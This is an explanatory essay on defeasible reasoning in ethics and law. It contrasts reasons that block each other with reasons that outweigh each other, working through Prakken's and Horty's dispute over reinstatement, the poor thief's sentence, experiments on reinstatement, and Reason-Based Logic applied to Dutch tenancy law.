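# Reasons that outweigh each other and reasons that block each other in moral and legal reasoning

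## Conflicting defaults and the ways one can defeat another

Defeasible reasoning supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone may reason well from true premises and still have to give up the conclusion after learning more. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, as is much of the reasoning in ethics and law. A promise normally creates an obligation, but a promise made under threat may not. The word "defeasible" comes from the philosophy of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, H. L. A. Hart told a meeting in 1949 that judges have to consider circumstances that defeat a contract claim even when the facts fit the standard definition of a contract. Philosophers of knowledge took the term from Hart. The philosopher John Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that computer scientists who did not know the philosophical work arrived at the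 same idea around 1980 and called it non-monotonic logic.

Here, a reason is a fact that counts for or against a conclusion or an action. When two reasons conflict, one may block the other, so that the blocked reason no longer bears on the case, or outweigh it, so that the weaker reason still applies but loses. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002), the computer scientist Henry Prakken suggested that reasons for the severity of punishment "do not block but just outweigh each other", and gave a sentencing example whose outcome depends on this difference.

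### Defaults and priorities

A default is a rule that supports its conclusion when its condition holds, unless something defeats it. The stock example is "Birds fly." A listener who accepts this default and hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. On hearing that Tweety is a penguin, the listener drops the conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. Deductive logic does not allow new information to remove a conclusion in this way, because whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them, a property logicians call monotony. The logics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) lack this property, hence their name.

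*Formalizing rules*, a chapter of Bart Verheij's doctoral thesis, shows that ordinary if-then statements cannot serve as defaults. Suppose one rule says that thieves are punishable, another says that minor first offenders are not, and John is both a thief and a minor first offender. If the rules are strict conditionals, they yield a contradiction about John, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including, in Verheij's example, Fermat's theorem and its denial. Even without John, the two conditionals entail that no minor first offender is a thief. As Verheij's discussion suggests, this is the wrong result, because announcing a rule of leniency does not stop minor first offenders from being thieves.

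The simplest way to settle conflicts between defaults is a priority, an order on the rules under which the higher one prevails. In Tweety's case, the rules are ranked by specificity. The penguin rule prevails because it uses more specific information: every penguin is a bird, but not every bird is a penguin. Rules can also be ranked by how much people trust their sources, and lawyers rank a higher law above a lower one and a later law above an earlier one. Sometimes nobody can find a basis for ranking the rules. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are generally pacifists, while Republicans generally are not. A cautious reasoner who cannot rank these two defaults draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

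A priority carries very little information. It fixes which of two rules is stronger and leaves open by how much.

### Rebutting and undercutting

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny a conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Pollock's example is an observer who concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it and that red light can make things look red when they are not. The lamp is an undercutting defeater because the observer can no longer infer the object's colour from how it looks, but has no evidence that it is another colour, since red things also look red in red light.

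Rebuttal is mutual, while undercutting goes only one way. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all white, and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. Each argument now counts against the other's conclusion, and something has to break the tie. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the argument from Herbert's word, but nothing Herbert said about swans counts against Simon's argument.

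Theorists disagree about whether priorities should affect undercutting. In ASPIC+, a standard framework for structured arguments, a rebuttal can fail because the argument it attacks has priority, while an undercutter succeeds whatever the priorities are. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) finds no basis for that exemption in legal disputes. It proposes replacing each undercutter with a norm that has the same condition, the opposite conclusion and a higher priority. This defeats the right norm when two norms conflict, but it also turns "this rule gives no ground for a fine here" into the stronger claim "there must be no fine", just as "the object is not red" is a stronger claim than "the lamp shining on it is red".

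Pollock classes the penguin case as undercutting, although it looks like a rebuttal because "Tweety does not fly" denies "Tweety flies". The inference from "bird" to "flies" rests on the high share of birds that fly, and the requirement of total evidence says that anyone reasoning from such shares ought to use the most complete description for which they know the figure. Once the reasoner knows that Tweety is a penguin, and that the share of flyers among penguins is different, they should no longer use the figure for birds in general. On this reading, the bird default stops applying rather than being outweighed by the penguin default. Pollock holds that every convincing example of specificity works in this way, and he accepts that some legal reasoning and some reasoning about duties have a similar requirement.

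### When the defeater itself falls

When there are more than two arguments, one that defeats another may itself be defeated by a third, so we need a test for which arguments stand. The usual test comes from Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* notes that many introductions to the field now begin with it. Dung ignores what the arguments contain and looks only at which attacks which. An argument stands if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated by some argument that stands.

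As worded, the test sounds circular because it defines "stands" in terms of itself. Dung's cautious version builds up the set of accepted arguments in steps. The first step accepts the arguments that nothing defeats. Each later step adds the arguments whose defeaters are all defeated by arguments already accepted. The process ends when there is nothing left to add.

Prakken applies the test after the priorities have done their work. In his terms one argument defeats another if the two conflict and the other is not preferred to it, and the defeat is strict if it does not also run the other way. Three arguments show the effect:

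- A: Tweety flies, because Tweety is a bird.
- B: Tweety does not fly, because Tweety is a penguin.
- C: Tweety flies, because Tweety is a magic penguin.

If the more specific default has priority, B strictly defeats A and C strictly defeats B. Nothing defeats C, so the first step gives {C}. The only defeater of A is B, and C defeats B, so the second step gives {A, C}. The third step adds nothing. C has restored A by defeating B, which logicians call reinstatement.

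The swan example works the same way. Simon's remark removes Herbert's argument, which restores the inference to white swans. In Dung's own example, a speaker from one of two warring countries blames the other government for the failure to negotiate, because it does not recognise the speaker's own. The opponent replies that the refusal is mutual. The two arguments attack each other, so the first step finds nothing to accept, as in the Nixon example. The speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it defeats the opponent's reply and the original accusation stands again.

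### Blocking, outweighing and aggregating

The philosopher John Horty objected to reinstating A on the grounds that Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, not because it is a bird. Reinstating A does no harm in this case, since A and C have the same conclusion, so Horty offered another case, which Prakken discusses, where the conclusions differ. Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires. New employees tend to have less than half a million. New employees in department X have at least half a million. The third default defeats the second, which was the only one opposing the first. Reinstating the first then implies that every new employee in department X is a millionaire, but the information supports only the conclusion that they have at least half a million.

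Horty concluded that reinstatement of this kind is invalid. Prakken kept reinstatement but changed the rules. He gave the general default an exception clause, so that it reads "Microsoft employees are millionaires unless they are exceptional", and added that new employees are exceptional. A recruit in department X is still new, and therefore still exceptional, even after the default about new employees has been defeated, so the general default still does not apply. Here one default can naturally be said to block another, because it makes the other inapplicable and unable to support any conclusion in the case, even if the blocking default is later defeated. Philosophers who write about reasons for action use a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes disablers, which are facts that stop something from being a reason. For example, a promise extracted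 by coercion may be no reason to do anything, in which case no opposing reason is needed to outweigh it.

Other defeated reasons should count again once their defeater is itself defeated. In another of Prakken's examples, John testifies that the suspect stabbed the victim, Bob that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al that the suspect did. Bob is more credible than John, and Al is more credible than Bob. Al's testimony defeats Bob's, and Prakken finds it quite reasonable to accept John's, since nothing else defeats it. Bob's testimony had outweighed John's, which means John's still applied and could count again if Bob's was defeated.

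In a formal system, whoever writes the rules decides whether a given defeat blocks or outweighs, but Prakken warns against adjusting the rules case by case to get the answer one wants. He asks for general principles, which he expects to vary with the domain. Total evidence is one such principle for statistical reasoning, and it explains why the general default about Microsoft employees should be excluded. Prakken does not apply it to moral reasons or the credibility of witnesses. He differs here from Pollock, who was willing to extend a similar requirement to parts of law and ethics.

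In all these examples, arguments oppose each other one at a time. But people often aggregate reasons, combining all the applicable ones on each side before comparing the sides, so a reason too weak to win alone can still affect the result. A small case shows how much the three treatments can differ. Omar has asked Nadia to come to his party, and he has also asked her to bring folding chairs. Each request gives her a reason of strength 2 to go. Her cold gives her a reason of strength 3 to stay home and rest.

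If Nadia weighs her cold against each request separately, she stays in, because the cold's weight of 3 exceeds each request's weight of 2. If she adds the requests together, she goes, because their combined weight of 4 exceeds 3. But if such requests among Omar's friends don't apply to anyone who is ill, the cold blocks both requests, and she stays in because the cold is the only reason left.

So far blocking and outweighing give the same result. Now her doctor tells her that resting does nothing for a cold like hers. This undercuts the inference from having a cold to staying in, but she still has the cold. If the cold had only outweighed the requests, nothing outweighs them now and she should go. If it had blocked them, they remain blocked because she is still ill, so she has no reason to go or to stay in.

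| How the requests fare | Before the doctor's advice | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cold blocks both | Stay in | No reason either way |
| The cold outweighs each | Stay in | Go |
| Nadia adds them together | Go | Go |

In the outweighing row, the cold wins because it is stronger than each request, so any numbers in the same order would give the same result. Aggregation depends on more than the order. If the cold's strength is raised from 3 to 5, it still beats each request separately, but it now also beats the pair, 5 to 4, and the verdict in the bottom left cell flips. Ranking single reasons therefore does not settle how strong several of them are together, and aggregation also needs a rule for combining them. Addition is only one candidate, because in accrual, where several reasons for one conclusion are combined, the joint case can be weaker than one of its parts.

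The rule for combining reasons need not be numerical. *On balance* (2015) explores a quantitative model of balancing in law, where earlier work had used sets and orderings, and *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* also represents the weights of reasons as numbers. But *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) reports that Trudy Govier, an argumentation theorist who defends talk of weight, holds that nobody can literally measure it. Reason-Based Logic, the system Verheij uses, ranks whole groups of reasons directly. In it, one can specify, without assigning numbers, that Omar's two requests together outweigh the cold.

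The statement that the two requests outweigh the cold applies only when the cold is the sole reason on the other side. If Nadia also has an early train to catch, that comparison no longer applies, and she needs a new one that weighs two reasons against two. With a priority between groups of rules, the requests would still defeat the cold, whatever other reasons were added. Verheij prefers the weighing version for cases like Nadia's because it gives no result until all the reasons on the losing side have been included.

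## Theft out of poverty during a riot

The sentencing example comes from a dispute about reinstatement. In 1997 Prakken and the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor published a logic for legal argument that ranks conflicting defaults and then applies Dung's cautious test. In *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), Horty pointed out problems with that system and with another by Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni. Prakken replied the following year, keeping the logic but giving up the way he and Sartor had usually written their defaults.

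### What Horty rejected

Horty rejected only some kinds of reinstatement. Suppose someone reports that Tweety is a penguin, which is a reason to think that Tweety does not fly, but the sighting turns out to have taken place in a blizzard. The blizzard removes the reason to think that Tweety is a penguin, so nothing opposes the inference from "bird" to "flies", and Horty does not object to it. Prakken calls this indirect reinstatement, because the third argument attacks the second at an earlier step. In direct reinstatement, all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions. The magic penguin is a direct case. Tweety really is a penguin, and the argument that Tweety therefore does not fly fails only because a stronger argument has the opposite conclusion.

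Horty's Microsoft example is also a direct case. Jeff is a new Microsoft employee in department X, and three defaults apply to him. As an employee, he has at least a million dollars (d1); as a new employee, less than half a million (d2); and as a new employee in department X, at least half a million (d3). The first default has the lowest priority and the third has the highest. When d3 defeats d2, d1 applies again, and the conclusion is that Jeff has at least a million dollars. Giving d3 the highest priority does not prevent this, because anyone with at least a million dollars also has at least half a million, so d3 and d1 do not conflict.

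### Exception clauses

Prakken blames the language of the example, which can express that one default is stronger than another but cannot express that one makes another inapplicable. With his exception clauses written out, the example has seven rules:

- r1: An employee has at least a million, unless exceptional as an employee.
- r2: A new employee is an employee.
- r3: A new employee has less than half a million, unless exceptional as a new employee.
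- r4: A new employee is exceptional as an employee.
- r5: A new employee in department X is a new employee.
- r6: A new employee in department X has at least half a million, unless exceptional within that group.
- r7: A new employee in department X is exceptional as a new employee.

Someone reasoning with these rules assumes as few exceptions as the facts allow. Jeff is new in department X, so r5 makes him a new employee and r2 makes him an employee. r4 makes him exceptional as an employee, which switches off r1, and r7 makes him exceptional as a new employee, which switches off r3. No rule makes him exceptional within department X, so r6 applies and he has at least half a million dollars. The rules leave open whether he has, for example, 600,000 dollars or 3 million.

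The clause that keeps the million from returning is r4, whose only condition is that Jeff is new. Nothing in r7 changes that.

Horty wanted to drop direct reinstatement, but an example from Prakken gives a reason against doing so. Horty's method builds arguments step by step and discards each one as soon as it meets an opposing argument at least as strong. In Prakken's example, Dixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a resident of Chicago. As with Nixon, the defaults about Quakers and Republicans tie. By default, pacifists have no guns and people in Chicago have guns, and the default about pacifists is stronger. On Horty's method, the arguments for and against Dixon's pacifism defeat each other immediately, so the reasoner never builds the argument from pacifism to having no gun. Nothing then opposes the default about Chicago, and the reasoner concludes that Dixon has a gun.

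That is a strange result for a method meant to be cautious, since Dixon may be a pacifist for all anyone knows. Dung's cautious test yields no conclusion about the gun. It also allows direct reinstatement, which Prakken thinks would be hard to remove without causing problems in cases like the gun.

### The poor thief's sentence

Prakken uses the sentencing example to argue that a stronger default should not always block a weaker one. It has three rules:

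- Theft rule: for theft, imprisonment of up to 6 years is acceptable.
- Poverty rule: for theft out of poverty, imprisonment of more than 3 years is not acceptable.
- Riot rule: for theft during a riot, only imprisonment of more than 4 years is acceptable.

A poor person steals during a riot. The riot rule has priority over the poverty rule, which has priority over the theft rule.

Suppose first that the stronger rules only outweigh the weaker ones. Nothing defeats the riot rule, so the sentence must be more than 4 years. The riot rule defeats the poverty rule, because the two together would rule out every possible sentence. Only the poverty rule excluded the 5 or 6 years that the theft rule allows, so the theft rule's maximum of 6 years now applies again. The sentence must therefore be more than 4 years and no more than 6, which is Prakken's answer.

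Now suppose we add a clause that makes theft out of poverty an exception to the theft rule, so that the poverty rule blocks the theft rule, as r4 blocked r1 for Jeff. The riot rule still defeats the limit of 3 years. But the thief is poor, so the exception holds and the theft rule does not apply. That leaves only the riot rule, which requires more than 4 years and sets no maximum.

Prakken likens the case to Microsoft because the strongest rule again has a logically weaker conclusion than the weakest rule. The comparison is loose, since having a million dollars entails having half a million, but a maximum of 6 years does not entail a minimum of 4. If the theft rule only set a maximum of 6 years, it would be compatible with the poverty rule's maximum of 3. The poverty rule would then never defeat it, and the example would contain no reinstatement. The two rules conflict because the theft rule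 also permits a sentence of 5 years, which the poverty rule forbids. But this permission also covers 2 years, which the riot rule forbids. We get Prakken's range if we treat the theft rule as both a permission and a maximum, and check each length of sentence separately.

| Sentence | Theft rule | Poverty rule | Riot rule | Acceptable if poverty outweighs the theft rule? | Acceptable if poverty blocks it? |
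| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | Allows | No objection | Forbids | No | No |
| 5 years | Allows | Forbids, but loses to the riot rule | No objection | Yes | Yes |
| 8 years | Forbids | Forbids, but loses to the riot rule | No objection | No | Yes |

The two treatments differ only in the last row, where the theft rule provides the only remaining objection to 8 years and blocking removes that objection.

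### Weighing or ranking

Prakken says only that the range of 4 to 6 years seems right. Comparing the poor thief with a well-off person who steals in the same riot gives a better argument for it. The poverty rule does not apply to the well-off thief, so the theft rule and the riot rule together give a range of 4 to 6 years. If poverty blocks the theft rule, the poor thief could get 8 years and the well-off thief could not. A circumstance that is supposed to reduce the sentence would have removed the 6-year maximum. This is hard to defend, and it counts heavily against blocking in this case.

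The same comparison is awkward for the claim that reasons here outweigh one another. If poverty only outweighs the theft rule, the riot rule defeats it and both thieves face the same sentencing range. A judge who weighed poverty against the riot would presumably give the poor thief a little less, perhaps four and a half years where the other gets five and a half. Prakken's rules allow this, since they fix only a range, but do not require it. More mitigating facts, such as the thief being a first offender and having a sick child to feed, would not change the range either if each had its own rule ranked below the riot rule, because the riot rule would defeat those rules one at a time.

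Outweighing in Prakken's sense is therefore a priority order combined with reinstatement, and the ranking of the three rules produces the whole result. It still differs from blocking, as a fourth rule shows. Under this rule, which is stronger than the other three, more than 4 years is not acceptable for a thief under 18. If the poor thief is 17, the new rule defeats the riot rule. If the riot rule had blocked the poverty rule, the poverty rule still does not apply, because the theft took place in a riot, and the maximum is 4 years. If the riot rule had only outweighed the poverty rule, the poverty rule applies again and lowers the maximum to 3 years, though the thief's poverty made no difference before the fourth rule was added.

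### Witnesses who contradict each other

The example of the three witnesses has the same structure as the Microsoft case, because John, the least credible witness, claims the most. Al's testimony defeats Bob's, which reinstates John's, so we come to believe in a stabbing that Al never mentioned. Prakken accepts this, although the parallel step about Jeff's million was a mistake.

Later in the same paper, Prakken considers a more complicated version of the example, in which one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says the suspect shot the victim. The witnesses agree that the suspect killed the victim, but Prakken thinks we should not believe even that, because each witness damages the other's credibility. He proposes as a general principle that a contradiction between two witnesses undercuts the testimony of both.

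Bob also contradicts John. By this principle, Bob's denial is a reason both to distrust John and to think his conclusion false, and John's testimony cannot be restored until both reasons are removed. Prakken therefore adds a rule that Al's statement, together with whatever special reasons there are for believing Al over Bob, cancels the doubt Bob cast on John. John's testimony then stands again. This result is plausible, but it depends on the extra rule as well as on the ranking of the witnesses. Prakken also remarks that a judge with two conflicting witnesses would ask them more questions, such as whether they heard any sound, before drawing a conclusion.

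### Do the clauses build in the answer?

Prakken sorts the three cases by domain: Jeff's is about statistics, the thief's is about morality, and the third is about the credibility of sources. A sceptic will reply that this makes the method unfalsifiable. We wrote r4 because we already knew that we should not conclude that Jeff is a millionaire, and we left out the matching clause for poverty because we wanted to keep the maximum of 6 years. Prakken's defence depends on the general principles he asks for. His examples of research aimed at finding them are Pollock's work on undercutting and the work of Jaap Hage and Verheij on legal rules and principles, which produced Reason-Based Logic.

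For statistics, the principle is total evidence, which Pollock stated exactly. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, describe his "subproperty defeater", by which conflicting statistics about a smaller class undercut any inference from the larger class that contains it. This yields r4 when the larger class is employees and the smaller is new employees, and r7 when the larger class is new employees and the smaller is the recruits of department X. Writing either clause requires no opinion about Jeff's wealth.

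The same kind of clause also solves another of Horty's puzzles. Larry is a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. By default, lawyers are rich but public defenders are not, and Brentwood residents are rich but renters there are not. Larry is surely not rich, since the more specific default in each pair says so. Dung's test cannot reach this conclusion from the four defaults alone. The default about public defenders beats the one about lawyers but only ties with the one about residents, and the default about renters beats the one about residents but only ties with the one about lawyers. Each of the four has an opponent that defeats it, so the first step accepts nothing. Prakken adds a clause making public defenders exceptional lawyers and another making renters exceptional residents. Nothing attacks these clauses, so the two arguments that Larry is rich fail and the two that he is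 not rich stand. Because this approach works on a second example, it is unlikely to be just an ad hoc fix for the first.

Prakken offers much less explanation for the case of the thief. He writes that a general reason for the outcome "could be" that reasons for the severity of punishment only outweigh each other, which comes close to restating the outcome. The case of the well-off thief suggests a firmer reason, which is that a circumstance that lowers the maximum punishment on its own should not raise it when other circumstances are present. That would settle how to treat mitigation in sentencing, but not how to treat moral reasons in general, because some of them, such as the coerced promise, plainly do disappear. Knowing that a reason is moral is therefore not enough to tell whether it is blocked or outweighed.

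Horty continued to reject direct reinstatement in his later work. In his lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he counts a default as defeated whenever a stronger default with a contrary conclusion applies, even if a third default defeats the stronger one. Jeff's case then needs no exception clauses, because d2 defeats d1 despite losing to d3. But the same definition leaves the poor thief's sentence without a maximum, since the poverty rule defeats the theft rule despite losing to the riot rule. It also prevents John's testimony from being accepted. Horty does let an undercut default return. In his example, a drug that makes everything look red cancels the inference from "looks red" to "is red", and an antidote restores it. He and Prakken agree about this example but disagree about whether an argument that has lost to a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion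 can still prevent a third argument from being accepted.

### What people do with a reinstated argument

Both sides of this dispute rely on intuitions about particular examples. Horty wrote that he knew of no other method in this area. Prakken wondered whose intuitions should count, since those of logicians are "hopelessly corrupted by overexposure to formalism", ordinary speakers may not understand the pattern in question, and teaching it to them would pass on the logicians' bias. He preferred to treat a surprising intuition as a reason to look for unstated information or a general pattern, though his own verdicts on the thief and the witnesses also begin as intuitions.

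Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested how people respond when an argument meets an objection and the objection is then countered. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one problem, the first argument is that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. The objection is that someone changed the battery today, so it is working. The counterargument is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Across six topics, participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) with the first argument alone, with the objection added, and with all three arguments.

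Average confidence started at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after the objection and rose to 5.2 after the reply to it. The remaining gap of 0.7 points was statistically significant. To check the quality of the replies, Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people to rate the objections' conclusions. Confidence in these conclusions fell from 5.1 to 4.1 when the reply was included. That is about the midpoint of the scale, where a statement is as likely to be false as true.

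A second study with 47 people compared this pattern with one in which two replies defeat the objection but also contradict each other. For example, the objection might rest on the claim that Cody is a bird, and the replies might be that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Dung's cautious test accepts nothing here, because the two replies defeat each other and so neither can be accepted at the first step. But the participants' confidence recovered about as well as it did with a single reply, and it made no detectable difference whether they preferred one of the two replies. Apparently it was enough for them that both replies ruled out Cody being a bird.

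Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the recovery was incomplete because people taking part in an experiment hold back objections they could raise themselves. When the experimenter raises one, they start to think of others, which the reply does not answer. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, tested this idea in three online experiments, recruiting 130 people for each. The first repeated the original design, and the 103 people who finished it gave average ratings of 5.61 at the start and 5.21 after the reply. The second showed all three arguments at once, so that no objection came as a surprise. If surprise were the cause, ratings should have been higher, but they averaged 5.12. In the third, participants first read general statements covering all the arguments to come, such as that nobody can change a car's battery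 when the garage is closed. Knowing how the argument might fail should have lowered their initial confidence, but their ratings rose at both stages and the gap between them remained.

Some theorists have cited the original result in support of the principle that an argument is stronger with no attackers than with attackers that other arguments have defeated. If that were right, a reinstated reason would be weaker than it was before the attack. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to support the principle. The participants may have read the arguments differently from the experimenters. "The battery is not working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so a participant could easily take the objection and the original premise as attacking each other. On that reading, the first argument is no longer simply accepted, even under Dung's theory. The order of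 presentation may also have affected the result, since the original argument always came first.

Neither team tested the kind of reinstatement that Horty rejects. In their problems, each new argument denies a premise of the one before it, as when the report of the blizzard undermines the sighting of the penguin. Horty accepts reinstatement of that kind. To test the disputed kind, an experiment would have to give people a case like Jeff's and ask about the millionaire, or one like the thief's and ask about the maximum sentence. Even with those results, Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues would want a further argument before changing any theory of how people ought to reason, because people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities and this is not generally considered a reason to revise probability theory.

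## Rules that replace principles: the sale of a rented house

Prakken hoped that the work of Hage and Verheij on legal rules would help explain when one reason blocks another. In *An Integrated View on Rules and Principles*, Verheij, Hage and van den Herik (1998) propose that a rule blocks the considerations its makers weighed when they made it. Their example is the rule in Dutch civil law that the sale of a house does not end an existing tenancy.

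The rule that purchase does not terminate a lease used to be in article 7A:1612 of the Civil Code and is now in article 7:226. Two principles bear on it. The principle that the law should protect people who live in a house against measures that threaten their enjoyment of it is a reason for the tenancy to continue. The principle that a contract binds only the people who made it is a reason against, because the buyer never agreed to the lease. The legislature decided that protecting the tenant mattered more. FLIB's legal guide *‘Purchase does not terminate lease’ explained* gives the rule's aim as preserving the tenant's right to enjoy the property.

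### From a valid norm to a conclusion

Reason-Based Logic, which Hage began in 1991 and then developed with Verheij, gives rules and principles the same form. Each links a condition to a conclusion, and "norm" will serve here as a word for both. The logic treats norms as objects, so its users can state facts about them, for example that one norm excludes another. A norm passes through several stages before it affects the result:

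- A norm is valid if the people who reason with it accept that it can support its conclusion.
- When the condition of a valid norm holds, the norm is either excluded or applicable. Reasoners treat it as applicable unless they can show that something excludes it.
- If a norm is applicable, the fact that meets its condition is a reason to apply it. There may also be reasons against applying it.
- If a norm applies, that fact is a reason for the norm's conclusion. There may be reasons against the conclusion too.

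*Reason-Based Logic*, a chapter of Verheij's thesis, introduces these stages through Mary and John, who are planning a picnic. The national weather report forecasts rain, but it is unreliable for their district. This excludes the norm of believing the forecast, so the forecast gives them no reason to expect rain. John's father, a farmer for more than twenty years, also expects rain, but the next morning the sky is cloudless. They weigh these two reasons and give the clear sky more weight. On the way, they hear the local radio station forecast rain before noon, which is a strong reason to expect it. Nothing excludes the norm this time, so it is applicable, but they decline to apply it because believing the forecast would spoil the trip.

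When there are reasons on both sides, the result depends on a relation called Outweighs, which compares whole sets of reasons, as in Nadia's case. If the reasons for a conclusion outweigh the reasons against it, the conclusion follows, provided that the comparison leaves out no reason against, such as Nadia's early train. It may leave out reasons in favour, on the assumption, which accrual can upset, that extra support cannot hurt. Two axioms govern the relation:

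- Two sets of reasons cannot each outweigh the other.
- If all the reasons point the same way, they outweigh the empty set on the other side.

The axioms allow a stalemate, in which neither set of reasons outweighs the other and no conclusion follows. The user has to supply every other comparison as a premise.

### When the owner sells

The analysis of a sale uses four norms. Three are the sale rule, the protection principle and the contract principle. The fourth is a general replacement rule: if one norm underlies another, and the other applies, then the underlying norm is excluded. The philosopher Joseph Raz had already written of exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, and the replacement rule supplies something similar. The derivation runs as follows:

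1. The owner has sold the house, so the condition of the sale rule holds. Nothing excludes the rule, so it is applicable.
2. The sale is therefore a reason to apply the rule. There is no reason against applying it, and by the second axiom one reason outweighs none, so the rule applies.
3. Because the rule applies, the sale is a reason for the tenancy to continue.
4. Both principles underlie the sale rule, which applies, so the replacement rule excludes them. Neither gives a reason, although their conditions hold.
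5. The sale is now the only reason that bears on the tenancy. It outweighs the empty set of reasons against, so the tenancy continues.

The legislature compared the tenant's protection with the buyer's freedom from the contract when it made the rule, so nobody has to compare them again when applying it. The rule also excludes the protection principle, even though that principle favours the same result. If the principle still applied, the tenant's interest would count twice, once directly and once through a rule that already takes it into account.

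### When the owner gives the house away

Suppose the owner gives the house to a nephew instead of selling it. The sale rule does not apply, so the replacement rule no longer excludes the principles underlying it, and both principles give reasons. The tenant's need for protection is a reason for continuing the tenancy, and the fact that the nephew is not a party to the lease is a reason against it. Because there are reasons on both sides, the axioms do not determine whether the tenancy continues. To conclude that it does, we must add the premise that the tenant's protection outweighs the nephew's freedom from the contract. Verheij and colleagues see good reasons to assume this, since the legislature weighed the same two principles for sales and favored the tenant.

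| | The owner sells the house | The owner gives it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale rule | Applies | Does not apply |
| Protection principle | Excluded | Applies |
| Contract principle | Excluded | Applies |
| Reasons to weigh | The sale against nothing | Protection against freedom from the contract |
| Extra premise about weight | Not needed | Needed |

The premise is plausible, because the tenant could lose the same home whether the house is sold or given away. A buyer can offer less for a house with a tenant in it. The nephew has no price to bargain over, but he paid nothing and could refuse the gift, so the tenant's case is, if anything, stronger than in a sale. However, Verheij and colleagues warn that weighing the principles may lead to a different result if further principles bear on a gift.

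They regard this as reasoning by analogy and describe two other ways to reconstruct it. A judge could treat the two principles as reasons for and against accepting a new rule about gifts. If accepted, the new rule would replace the principles, just as the sale rule does. Or the judge could treat the principles as reasons for and against applying the sale rule itself to the gift, because in Reason-Based Logic a norm can apply even when its condition does not hold.

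Hage (2024), in *How Law's Nature Influences Law's Logic*, later added to this last version that a rule's not being applicable is a reason against applying it, which the rule's purpose may outweigh. In his example, a rule forbids homeowners to have a tree within two metres of a neighbour's garden, and there is good reason to extend it to people who lease their homes. If the nephew's case is treated the same way, there are two reasons against applying the sale rule, namely that he is not bound by the lease and that nobody sold anything. The legislature compared the tenant's protection only with the first reason. Since a comparison may not leave out a reason against the conclusion, the judge needs a new comparison that includes both.

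### A principle the legislature did not weigh

Suppose instead that the owner sells to a couple with a disabled child. The couple bought the house because it is the only one near the child's school with a ground-floor bedroom. Suppose also that the law recognises a third principle, that owners may live in their own house when they urgently need it. The legislature did not consider this principle when it made the sale rule. The third principle does not underlie the rule, so the rule does not exclude it. We now have to weigh the sale against the buyers' need.

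The other two principles are missing from this comparison. In a footnote, Verheij and colleagues credit Prakken with observing that the replacement rule still excludes these two principles, so they cannot interact with the new one. Verheij and colleagues concede that this does not always seem desirable and call for further study.

Invented numbers can illustrate what can go wrong, although the logic uses none. Protection has a weight of 5, freedom from the contract 3 and the buyers' need 3, and weights on the same side add up. Before the need arose, protection outweighed freedom from the contract by 5 to 3. If all three principles count, protection is outweighed by 6 to 5 and the tenancy ends. But if the sale rule has replaced the first two, the buyers' need is weighed only against the sale, and someone has to give the sale a weight. If the sale has protection's full 5, the tenancy continues.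 If it has only 2, the margin by which protection outweighed freedom from the contract, the tenancy ends, as it did when everything counted. Replacement is therefore guaranteed to give the same verdict as weighing everything only if the rule's weight equals that margin. One could argue for a higher weight because tenants and buyers plan around the rule, but that would be a further reason, which the two principles do not contain.

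One way to fix this is to drop the sale rule whenever an outside principle interferes and weigh all the principles afresh. This would bring back the missing reasons without counting any of them twice. But every new consideration would then reopen the legislature's choice, and a rule exists largely to prevent that.

If the sale rule fails, the effect on the two principles depends on how it fails. If the buyers' need outweighs the sale, the rule still applies, because a norm can apply even when the reason it gives is outweighed. The rule therefore still excludes both principles, which is blocking, as in Jeff's case. But a court might refuse to apply the rule, perhaps because the tenant moved away years ago and the rule would protect nobody's home. The rule then no longer excludes anything, and the contract principle counts again.

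### Are rules and principles different in logic?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that "the difference between legal principles and legal rules is a logical distinction". He held that rules are all-or-nothing, like a rule that a will is invalid unless three witnesses have signed it, while principles have weight. Verheij and colleagues list three observations that seem to support this. A rule seems to lead directly to its conclusion, while a principle seems to give only a reason for it. Two conflicting rules seem to produce a contradiction, while two conflicting principles only need to be weighed. A rule also seems to work independently of other norms, while the effect of a principle depends on which other principles are present.

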